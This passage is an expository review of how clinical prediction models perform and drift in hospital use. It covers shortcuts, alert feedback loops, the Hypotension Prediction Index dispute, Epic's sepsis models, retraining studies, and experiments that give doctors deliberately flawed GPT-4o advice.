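Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber found in 2018 that medical records can predict survival through information that has little to do with the body. They examined 272 laboratory tests in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered at all was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. They could compare the timing of the order, such as the hour, with the test result for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor of survival for 118 of them.

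The time of a blood test may help a model predict a patient's outcome because it reflects a doctor's judgement. Wards take most routine samples in the morning, and a doctor who orders one at 3 a.m. is probably worried about the patient. A model that uses the recorded time may therefore predict well partly because its predictions reflect what the staff already suspect.

Such a model is also fragile. If the hospital moves its routine samples to the early morning, a test at 3 a.m. no longer means that a clinician was worried. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls such changes workflow-induced drift and points out that they can alter what the data mean as well as how often each value occurs. If staff also begin to wait for the model's output before they worry about a patient, they will place fewer of the night-time orders it depends on.

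The hour of a blood test can be a useful predictor even though it does nothing to the patient. A doctor relying on physiology might wrongly dismiss it as nonsense on seeing it high on a list of inputs. Someone who knows the ward's routine is more likely to see why the input works and when it will stop working.

A shortcut is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A well-known medical example comes from John Zech and colleagues, who trained neural networks in 2018 to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. In one experiment, they pooled images from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% showed pneumonia, with images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

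Zech's group also showed that a network could identify which hospital an image came from almost without error. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every image from the National Institutes of Health would have reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the pooled data. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5, because all the images would tie. Testing at each site separately would therefore expose this shortcut, but not all shortcuts. For example, hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so signs of a portable machine can predict pneumonia within a single hospital.

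A radiologist could disagree with the network about an individual image but might not discover why it was wrong. Some of the clues, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, are easy to see once someone looks for them, but differences in how two hospitals process their images can be spread faintly over the whole picture.

### A useful alert that destroys its own evidence

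In the asthma case, the training records already included the treatment that hid the risk. A successful model can also hide a risk by prompting clinicians to treat it. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of a sepsis alert. Clinicians act on it, and their actions shape the data used to train the next version.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 patients, a model flags 1,000 who have a certain pattern of falling blood pressure and fast breathing. Without help, 20% of them would deteriorate, compared with 5% of the rest. The hospital switches the alert on, nurses and doctors treat the flagged patients early, and the treatment prevents four out of five deteriorations. (All the numbers are invented.)

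| | Patients | Deteriorate before the alert | Deteriorate with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 40 (4%) |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 450 (5%) |

The alert has spared 160 patients, but its performance statistics now make it look worthless. Its positive predictive value has dropped from 20% to 4%, and the AUROC of the flag has dropped from a modest 0.61 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. An auditor who looked only at these figures might recommend switching the alert off.

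Retraining makes the problem worse. In the new data, patients with falling blood pressure and fast breathing deteriorate less often than everyone else, so the retrained model gives them a low risk score and the alert stops. If staff have come to rely on the alert, they stop treating these patients early, and the number who deteriorate returns to 200. Retraining again on those data would bring the alert back.

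One remedy is to record who received early treatment and estimate the risk separately with and without it. This requires data on flagged patients who went untreated, and there are none if staff treat every flagged patient. When staff do leave some untreated, they probably choose the ones who look well, so the model will underestimate how dangerous the pattern is without treatment.

A nurse who knows some physiology could catch the retrained model's mistake at the bedside, because a falling blood pressure with fast breathing is plainly not reassuring. In the formula that includes treatments, physiological knowledge concerns $P(y \mid x, a)$, the course of an illness under a given treatment. It can expose a model that contradicts a known mechanism, if someone can see the contradiction. It helps very little in estimating $P(a \mid x)$, which depends on how the hospital works, or $P(y)$, the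 outcome's overall frequency, which somebody has to count. Careful thought about one patient would not reveal that alerts are now right 14% of the time instead of 47%.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) ought to be easier to check against physiology, because its only input is the patient's blood pressure. Anaesthetists try to keep the mean arterial pressure above about 65 millimetres of mercury during surgery, since patients who spend longer below that level more often have kidney and heart damage afterwards. Edwards Lifesciences built the HPI into its monitors to warn of a drop before it happens.

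A catheter in an artery, or a cuff on a finger, records the wave of pressure that each heartbeat produces. The software measures the shape of the wave in many ways and combines the measurements by logistic regression. In outline,

$$\text{HPI} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 z_1 + \dots + b_{23} z_{23})}},$$

where the $z$'s are 23 features of the wave and the $b$'s are their weights. According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, the developers chose the 23 from 3,022 individual features and about 2.6 million combinations. The result is a number from 0 to 100, with an alarm normally set at 85. A higher value means that the model expects a mean pressure below 65 for at least a minute, within the next 5 to 15 minutes. The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, but the company keeps the features and weights to itself,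 so this black box is a product of secrecy alone.

The first published results reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting low blood pressure five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen thought this was too good. The published curve implied an alarm level at which the index caught more than 60% of episodes without a single false alarm. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (Wijeysundera and colleagues, 2022) also called such accuracy unlikely, because pressure can fall during an operation through blood loss, the surgeon's handling of tissue or the widening of vessels under anaesthesia. Physiological knowledge gave good reason to suspect the results, but finding the fault required reading how the developers had selected their data.

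For patients who developed low blood pressure, the developers took readings from 5, 10 or 15 minutes beforehand, whatever the pressure was at that moment. They took the comparison readings from the middle of half-hour stretches in which the mean pressure stayed above 75. A reading of 75 or below could therefore appear in the data only if low pressure followed, so a model could predict low pressure from any such reading with complete certainty. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the healthy group, after which a model could call everyone under 60 ill and never be wrong.

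In real patients, however, a mean pressure of 72 was followed by a pressure below 65 within 15 minutes only 18% of the time, according to data the developers published later. The selection had built a distribution shift into the product before any hospital bought it. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that, as a result, the index had learned little except the current pressure, which the monitor already displays.

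The same method makes the published predictive values meaningless, because they depend on how many episodes and comparison readings the researchers choose to include. One validation study reported a positive predictive value of 12.6% and the original paper reported 93.2%, at different alarm levels. Neither figure is the chance that a patient whose alarm has just sounded will develop low blood pressure.

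### The developers' reply

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) answered with data from 2,022 patients. They repeated the original analysis, then ran a "forward" one that took nearly every reading in turn and checked what happened next. They also tested the current mean pressure as a predictor. Five of the fourteen authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received fees or research money from it. The AUROCs for patients with an arterial catheter were as follows.

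| Minutes ahead | HPI, original method | HPI, forward method | Current mean pressure, forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts well whichever method one uses. That is fair, but the last column supports the critics' main point, because reading the pressure off the screen did as well as the index at every interval. The original method did exaggerate the index's accuracy, though less than the critics might have expected.

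The reply gives several reasons to discount that column. One is that any slowly changing quantity predicts itself. A heart rate of 52 is more likely than a rate of 90 to be below 50 in ten minutes, and in these data heart rate predicted its own fall below 50 with an AUROC of 0.98. This is true, but it doesn't make the prediction less useful to an anaesthetist. If the index largely follows the pressure, it also makes a high AUROC for the index less impressive. Another reason is that treating everyone whose pressure reaches 72 would mean treating 82% of them needlessly. That would be a good argument if the index's own alarms were much more reliable.

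Davies and colleagues also deny that the index merely copies the pressure. None of the 23 features is the mean pressure itself, and at a pressure of exactly 75 the index ranged from 7 to 98. However, the criticism was about readings below 75, and a combination of features can reproduce a quantity that is not among them. Davies and colleagues calculated that pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025), a review, cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which other researchers found a closer match, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Part of the gap may come from the choice of statistic, because a rank correlation can be nearly perfect even when the relation is curved.

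Their point about treatment is sound, and is another example of the feedback problem. If an anaesthetist responds to an alarm and prevents the drop in pressure, the alarm counts as false. The researchers had no record of treatments, so they excluded periods in which the pressure jumped suddenly. The results were similar when they included those periods.

### Is the alarm better than a plain pressure alarm?

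In *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (2024), Mulder and colleagues compared the index's alarms with a simpler alarm set to sound at a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg. Low pressure followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of the simpler alarms. The group suggested that hospitals could replace the index with the simpler alarm.

In a Dutch study, *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) found that the index's advantage over a plain pressure alarm came from waiting to see whether a dip would last. They analysed 448 episodes of low pressure in 91 patients whose anaesthetists could not see the index. They focused on the full-screen warning that the monitor shows when the index has stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds. Low pressure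 followed 56% of these warnings, but only 27% of plain alarms at a pressure of 72. The difference disappeared when they applied the same 40-second rule to the plain alarm. Three of these researchers had also signed the developers' reply.

The index also gave little time to prepare. Its on-screen warnings came an average of 2.6 minutes before the drop, no earlier than a simple alarm set at a mean pressure of 72 or 73 mmHg. The margin may be even smaller in intensive care. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026) followed patients receiving kidney replacement therapy and found that mean pressure was already about 63 mmHg when a correct alarm sounded. The typical patient set off 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false.

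The index doesn't identify the cause of a drop in blood pressure either. In *Effects of Pneumoperitoneum on Mean Arterial Pressure and Hypotension Prediction Index Responses* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues removed 600 millilitres of blood, about a fifth of the total, from anaesthetised pigs. The average index rose from roughly 50 to the low or middle 70s as the mean pressure fell to about 61. In an earlier experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, the index also rose after pigs were given a drug that weakens the heartbeat. A high index would therefore not have helped the doctors treating the woman with a pressure of 82/48 to choose between giving her blood and supporting her heart.

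### Less low pressure, but no fewer injured kidneys

A tool that predicts no better than the current pressure could still help if it made anaesthetists act sooner, and trials suggest that it does. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight randomised trials in abdominal surgery, with 1,534 patients. In the trials that measured it, patients treated using the index spent about 20 minutes less with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. But the anaesthetists knew which patients were in which group, and the reviewers rated these pressure results as at high risk of bias. Kidney injury, other complications, deaths and length of stay did not differ reliably between the groups.

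*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) was the largest of the trials and had the best chance of finding a benefit to patients. It randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals, without any involvement from Edwards. In the group guided by the index, when the value passed 80, anaesthetists used other measurements, such as how much the heart's output varied with each breath, to choose between fluid and drugs. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of these patients and 7.0% of those given ordinary care. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the margin of error runs from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of about half. The trial did not record blood pressure during the operations, so it is unclear whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or whether preventing it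 failed to protect the kidneys.

Smaller trials point to the second explanation. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung surgery trial in which the index reduced low blood pressure, yet kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without. Patients may benefit in other ways, since *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026), a trial of 96 women having planned caesareans, found less low blood pressure, nausea and vomiting in the index group. The comparison group had ordinary blood pressure monitoring, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of a different monitor and closer attention. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, the protocol for a blinded Dutch trial, describes a fairer test, in which one group's anaesthetists respond to the index and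 the other's to a plain alarm at a pressure between 70 and 75.

In *Beyond the numbers*, Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) explain why fewer minutes of low blood pressure might not help the kidneys. Low pressure may be a sign that the patient is frail or the operation difficult, much as extra heartbeats were a sign of danger in CAST, and treating the sign would then do little. Blood flow through the kidney also depends on the difference between its arterial and venous pressures. Inflating the abdomen with gas for keyhole surgery can raise the venous pressure. If the arterial pressure is 70 and the venous pressure rises from 5 to 15, the difference falls from 65 to 55, but the number that the index predicts does not change.

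The treatment also has risks. Patients in the index group of the large trial received more of the drugs that raise blood pressure, partly by tightening vessels, and it is uncertain how those drugs affect the kidneys of patients who have enough fluid and are not in shock. Passos and colleagues do not conclude that pressure is unimportant, and they cite an earlier trial in which fewer organs failed when anaesthetists based each patient's target on their usual blood pressure. The HPI uses the same threshold of 65 for everyone, including people with long-standing high blood pressure, whose kidneys may need a higher pressure.

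## Follow-up studies of models in hospital use

The best-known tests of a model in hospital use are of Epic's sepsis model. Most measure how well the model works when a new hospital first tests it. Fewer studies have followed one model in one place for a year or more, which could show it getting worse, and these are more recent.

### The first Epic model in Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company's material gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC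 of 0.63. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model by then.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays, so for every 1,000 stays the model detected about 22 of 66 septic patients and raised about 159 false alerts.

Epic objected to the threshold and recommended a higher one for doctors and nurses to reduce false alerts, according to a company statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would produce fewer of them, but the model was already missing two thirds of the septic patients and would then miss more. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

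The dispute over how to define sepsis was more serious. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria that also identify when sepsis began. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. A code records that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but not when. If the score rises only after doctors have begun treatment, an analysis based on codes can still count the prediction as correct.

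The definition of sepsis could account for much of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's range. That study used different patients, so the definition may not explain all of the gap. But a nurse needs the warning before treatment starts, and an analysis that leaves out timing cannot show whether the model provides it by then.

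### Predictions made before treatment

In 2024, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the first version using only the predictions it made before clinicians began treating sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected that suspicion. A doctor who then saw the score rise could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

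*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Among septic patients who had an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Sepsis followed within six hours for 7.6% of alerts, and 31.4% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis at any time during their stay.

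The newer version, which Epic released in 2022, seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it against the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate blood test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each of four health systems. When the model was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the health system.

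Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop when they counted only predictions made before antibiotics or cultures. But when they counted only those made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under the definition used for training fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis. Another measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, rose under the same restriction. This suggests that the restriction also changed which patients they were comparing, so the fall in AUROC may exaggerate the model's dependence on doctors' suspicions.

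### Do patients do better?

There is little evidence that even accurate alerts improve patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that suggests a benefit from the Epic model. Cull's group compared periods before and after alerts began and reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower in the later period. They identified septic patients from billing codes.

Comparing death rates among patients with a sepsis code before and after alerts are introduced can show an improvement even if the alerts saved nobody. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with the code die before the alerts begin. Staff then look harder for sepsis and also record it in 50 patients with milder illness, 2 of whom die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alerts changed no patient's outcome.

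A before-and-after study also cannot show whether a simpler alert, such as one triggered by abnormal temperature, pulse and white cell count, would have done as well. In the four-system validation, the newer Epic model ranked patients more accurately than simple scores of that kind, but the study did not test whether the model reduces deaths. To find out, a hospital would have to assign some wards or patients to the model and others to the simpler alert, then compare deaths.

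### The same model in different hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023). The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two hospitals where fewer than 5% had it. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports one explanation, which is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

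The newer version shows the same pattern. Dutta and colleagues found that it predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Doctors most need help identifying sepsis in intensive care, because many patients there have a fast pulse and low blood pressure, which may come from bleeding, heart failure or sepsis. The score is also least able to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in that setting.

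*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published tests of several Epic models. For the first sepsis model, the average AUROC was 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any particular hospital. The average also draws on few sources, since nine of the eleven results came from the Lyons study and the other two from the University of Michigan.

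Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80. Epic's model for predicting death within a year averaged 0.76, well below the company's 0.89.

Epic told TechTarget, in a statement for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that these studies mostly tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. That is a reasonable defence of the new version, but as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one, while 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, used the new one.

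### The newer version at four health systems

The validation across four health systems covers 227,091 visits. Each system had first trained the newer model further on its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold separately for each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
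| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The newer version of Epic's model did better than the old one at all four sites, and its AUROC roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 found in Epic's own tests. The site still mattered about as much as the version, because the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites. Alert thresholds also varied widely. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites, so a doctor who moves between hospitals cannot assume that the same score means the same thing.

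Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when there is no blood count yet, so the validation excluded patients who became septic before then, though a hospital would want to catch them. In Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. For the remaining patients, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The alerts were also live during the study, and the definition of sepsis required orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change when the new model replaced the old, which suggests that this effect was small.

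The AUROCs in the table are calculated from a single score per hospital visit, but staff see alerts as they arrive during the stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the newer version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. With a single score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

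The usual method makes the model look better than it is because it treats septic and non-septic patients differently. Tuttle and colleagues explain that for septic patients, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For other patients, it takes the highest score from the whole stay, which is often only a few hours long, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm.

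Many hospitals silence alerts for some hours after each one to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

Other teams that scored every prediction reported higher AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with a locally trained model and the same eight-hour window, and the four-system validation found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Part of the difference may come from local training and part from the method, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged. Sepsis usually began soon after arrival in their hospitals, but that pattern can't raise a model's AUROC when patients are compared only with others at the same hour of their stay.

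### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models work well in a new place without local training. Duke University in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on records from 2014 and 2015, and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the study, gives results for 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021, during a pandemic and several years after the training data were recorded. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96.

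The study tested the model under favourable conditions. All the patients started in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to pick out, and the highest AUROC came from a department with no hospital attached. The researchers, many of whom worked at Duke, also used the original project's definition of sepsis, which consists largely of abnormal vital signs and laboratory results that are also among the model's inputs. No clinician in Ohio saw the predictions, so the study shows that the model could recognise patients who met this definition but not that it would improve their care.

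The model's alerts were no more reliable than Epic's, despite its higher AUROC. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct. The two products' studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients and how many alerts it would raise, but not its calibration. A hospital could use these results to decide whom a nurse should see first, but not to judge a patient's actual risk.

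### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time. The table gives each measure before installation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System and what it predicts | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
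| B: sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialist clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. To find it, researchers fit the line

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the risk that the model predicted and $q$ is the rate at which such patients had the outcome. The slope is $b$, and perfect calibration means $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $a$ stayed at 0 while $b$ fell to 0.71, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have the outcome about 73% of the time. Those with a predicted risk of 5% would have it about 11% of the time, so a ward that relaxed about its "5%" patients would be underestimating their danger by half. In System A the intercept $a$ moved as well, so its actual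 errors would differ from these.

In Systems A and B, calibration was clearly worse within six months, but the AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong. System D's AUROC, by contrast, fell by 0.03 in the first six months, and by the end it had fallen more than that of any other system.

Kopanitsa then found that the decline in calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. In System A, the standardised association with the slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late ones, compared with −0.18 for changes in how common the outcome was and −0.05 for changes in age and other demographics. The inputs most often missing in Systems A and B were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a laboratory starts to report results an hour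 later, the model still produces a score on schedule, but without those results.

This fits the idea that a model can fail because hospital routine changes while its patients stay the same, but does not prove it. Patient demographics may have changed too little to have much effect, and Kopanitsa warns against concluding that they are irrelevant. Data problems and calibration can also worsen together over two years for unrelated reasons. The main analysis accounted for time, but it could not show that missing data caused the decline.

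Some of the decline could reflect successful treatment. Ward teams saw System A's scores, and if they treated high-risk patients early enough to avoid intensive care, the predictions would look too high. However, the share of patients who had the outcome stayed close to 9%, which suggests that any such effect was not large. Other researchers cannot check whether the same products declined elsewhere because all four systems are anonymous, and the rates of decline may not apply to other hospitals because the systems belong to one organisation.

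### Why ranking can survive when the risks are wrong

Suppose that a model divides patients into two equal groups and correctly predicts risks of 10% and 30%. A new treatment then halves everyone's risk, to 5% and 15%, but the model continues to predict 10% and 30%. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and its AUROC falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, but every predicted risk is now double the true risk. If the hospital sends a specialist team to every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, the team now visits the entire higher-risk group, whose true risk is 15%.

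A model ranks patients less accurately when a change affects some of them much more than others. If a radiology department scans only half of its patients with a new method that raises the model's scores, the model can rank a healthy person scanned the new way above a sick one scanned the old way. Such changes may explain why System D, which relies on scans, lost more of its AUROC.

A change in the mix of patients can also hide a problem, because an influx of people with minor complaints can raise the AUROC even if the model's predictions are no more accurate for any of them.

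### What retraining achieved

Williams and colleagues used records of past visits to an emergency department in Perth, Australia, to study how a model's performance would have changed over six years. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted to hospital, using what nurses record on arrival. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

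Without retraining, the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates) rose from 0.012 in the training years to a mean of 0.047. The AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 of the training years. Some of the rise in calibration error may have occurred because models usually score best on the data used to build them. But most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, and the worst quarter was early 2022, when the first major wave of COVID-19 reached Western Australia.

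Hospitals might use such a model to plan beds by adding up all the patients' admission risks for the day. The old model's total was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. With about 208 visits a day, an error of less than 4 percentage points per patient would produce that if all the errors went in the same direction.

Retraining every six months cut the calibration error to 0.026 and the bed error to 4.0, and raised the AUROC to 0.893. Retraining every three months did no better. Even the retrained models got worse at predicting beds over the six years. Each round of retraining used all the earlier data, so Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes had too little influence on the models. Training on data from a shorter period might help, although it would include fewer examples of rare illnesses.

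The same group found more reason to retrain often at a children's hospital in the same city. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), they tested ten retraining schedules on five years of visits. Without retraining, the model's error rose from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, because it increasingly predicted too few admissions. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.80. The average error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly retraining, and 4.1 with yearly retraining. The difference between weekly and monthly retraining could be due to chance.

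Both studies are simulations in which nobody acted on the predictions, so they leave out the feedback that can make retraining harmful when clinicians do. Their models also predict a staff decision, whether to admit a patient, rather than the course of a disease. If a hospital opens a short-stay ward, it may admit more patients with the same symptoms, and an admissions model would then become less accurate even though the illnesses had not changed. A model that predicts organ failure might need retraining less often, or for different reasons.

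### Warning signs that need no outcomes

A hospital cannot measure a model's calibration until it knows what happened to its patients. Learning the outcomes took one to three days for Kopanitsa's System A, but two to eight weeks for System C, because doctors had to confirm the diagnosis. Missing and late inputs, however, are visible as soon as the model runs. In Kopanitsa's data, they became more common before calibration worsened or at about the same time, and this held when the analysis left out any one of the four systems. The study did not establish how much missing data should trigger a review, or how often such a trigger would be a false alarm.

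A hospital can also compare its current patients with those in the training data. Williams and colleagues used the population stability index,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (n_i - t_i)\,\ln\frac{n_i}{t_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the share of patients in category $i$ in the training data and $n_i$ is the share now. The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and they treated values above 0.25 as a high degree of change. If the share of patients who arrive with a fever rose from 10% to 30%, for example, the index for fever would be about 0.27.

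The results show why such an alarm is hard to use. At the first Perth hospital, the index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters, so the alarm would have sounded for nearly six years, including long periods when the model was working reasonably well. The index for age stayed below 0.02, even though patients were on average 1.7 years older by the end.

Another method is to train a second model to tell old visits from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the inputs have probably changed little. At the children's hospital, its AUROC reached 0.92 to 0.99 for visits from 2022 onwards, when the admission model that nobody had retrained was failing. At the other hospital the AUROC was only 0.70, but predictions there deteriorated too. A harmless change, such as a new name for an old complaint, can also produce a high AUROC, so someone who knows the department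 still has to find out what changed.

All of these checks use only the inputs, so they would miss concept drift in which patients look the same as before but their risk has changed.

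## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

When a hospital's checks miss a failing model, only the clinicians who read its outputs can still notice the failure. Researchers test whether clinicians would notice by giving them cases with known answers, planting errors in the AI's advice on some of those cases, and measuring how often the clinicians repeat the errors.

How much harm wrong advice appears to do depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. A trial that compares correct with wrong advice will find a gap of 25 points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice. To measure the harm alone, researchers can include a group that gets no advice or ask each doctor for an answer before showing the advice.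 Asking first changes the task, though, because people who have committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it.

### A chatbot with errors in half its answers

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could consult ordinary reference sources and a recommendation from GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

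Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

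These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss on a case with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

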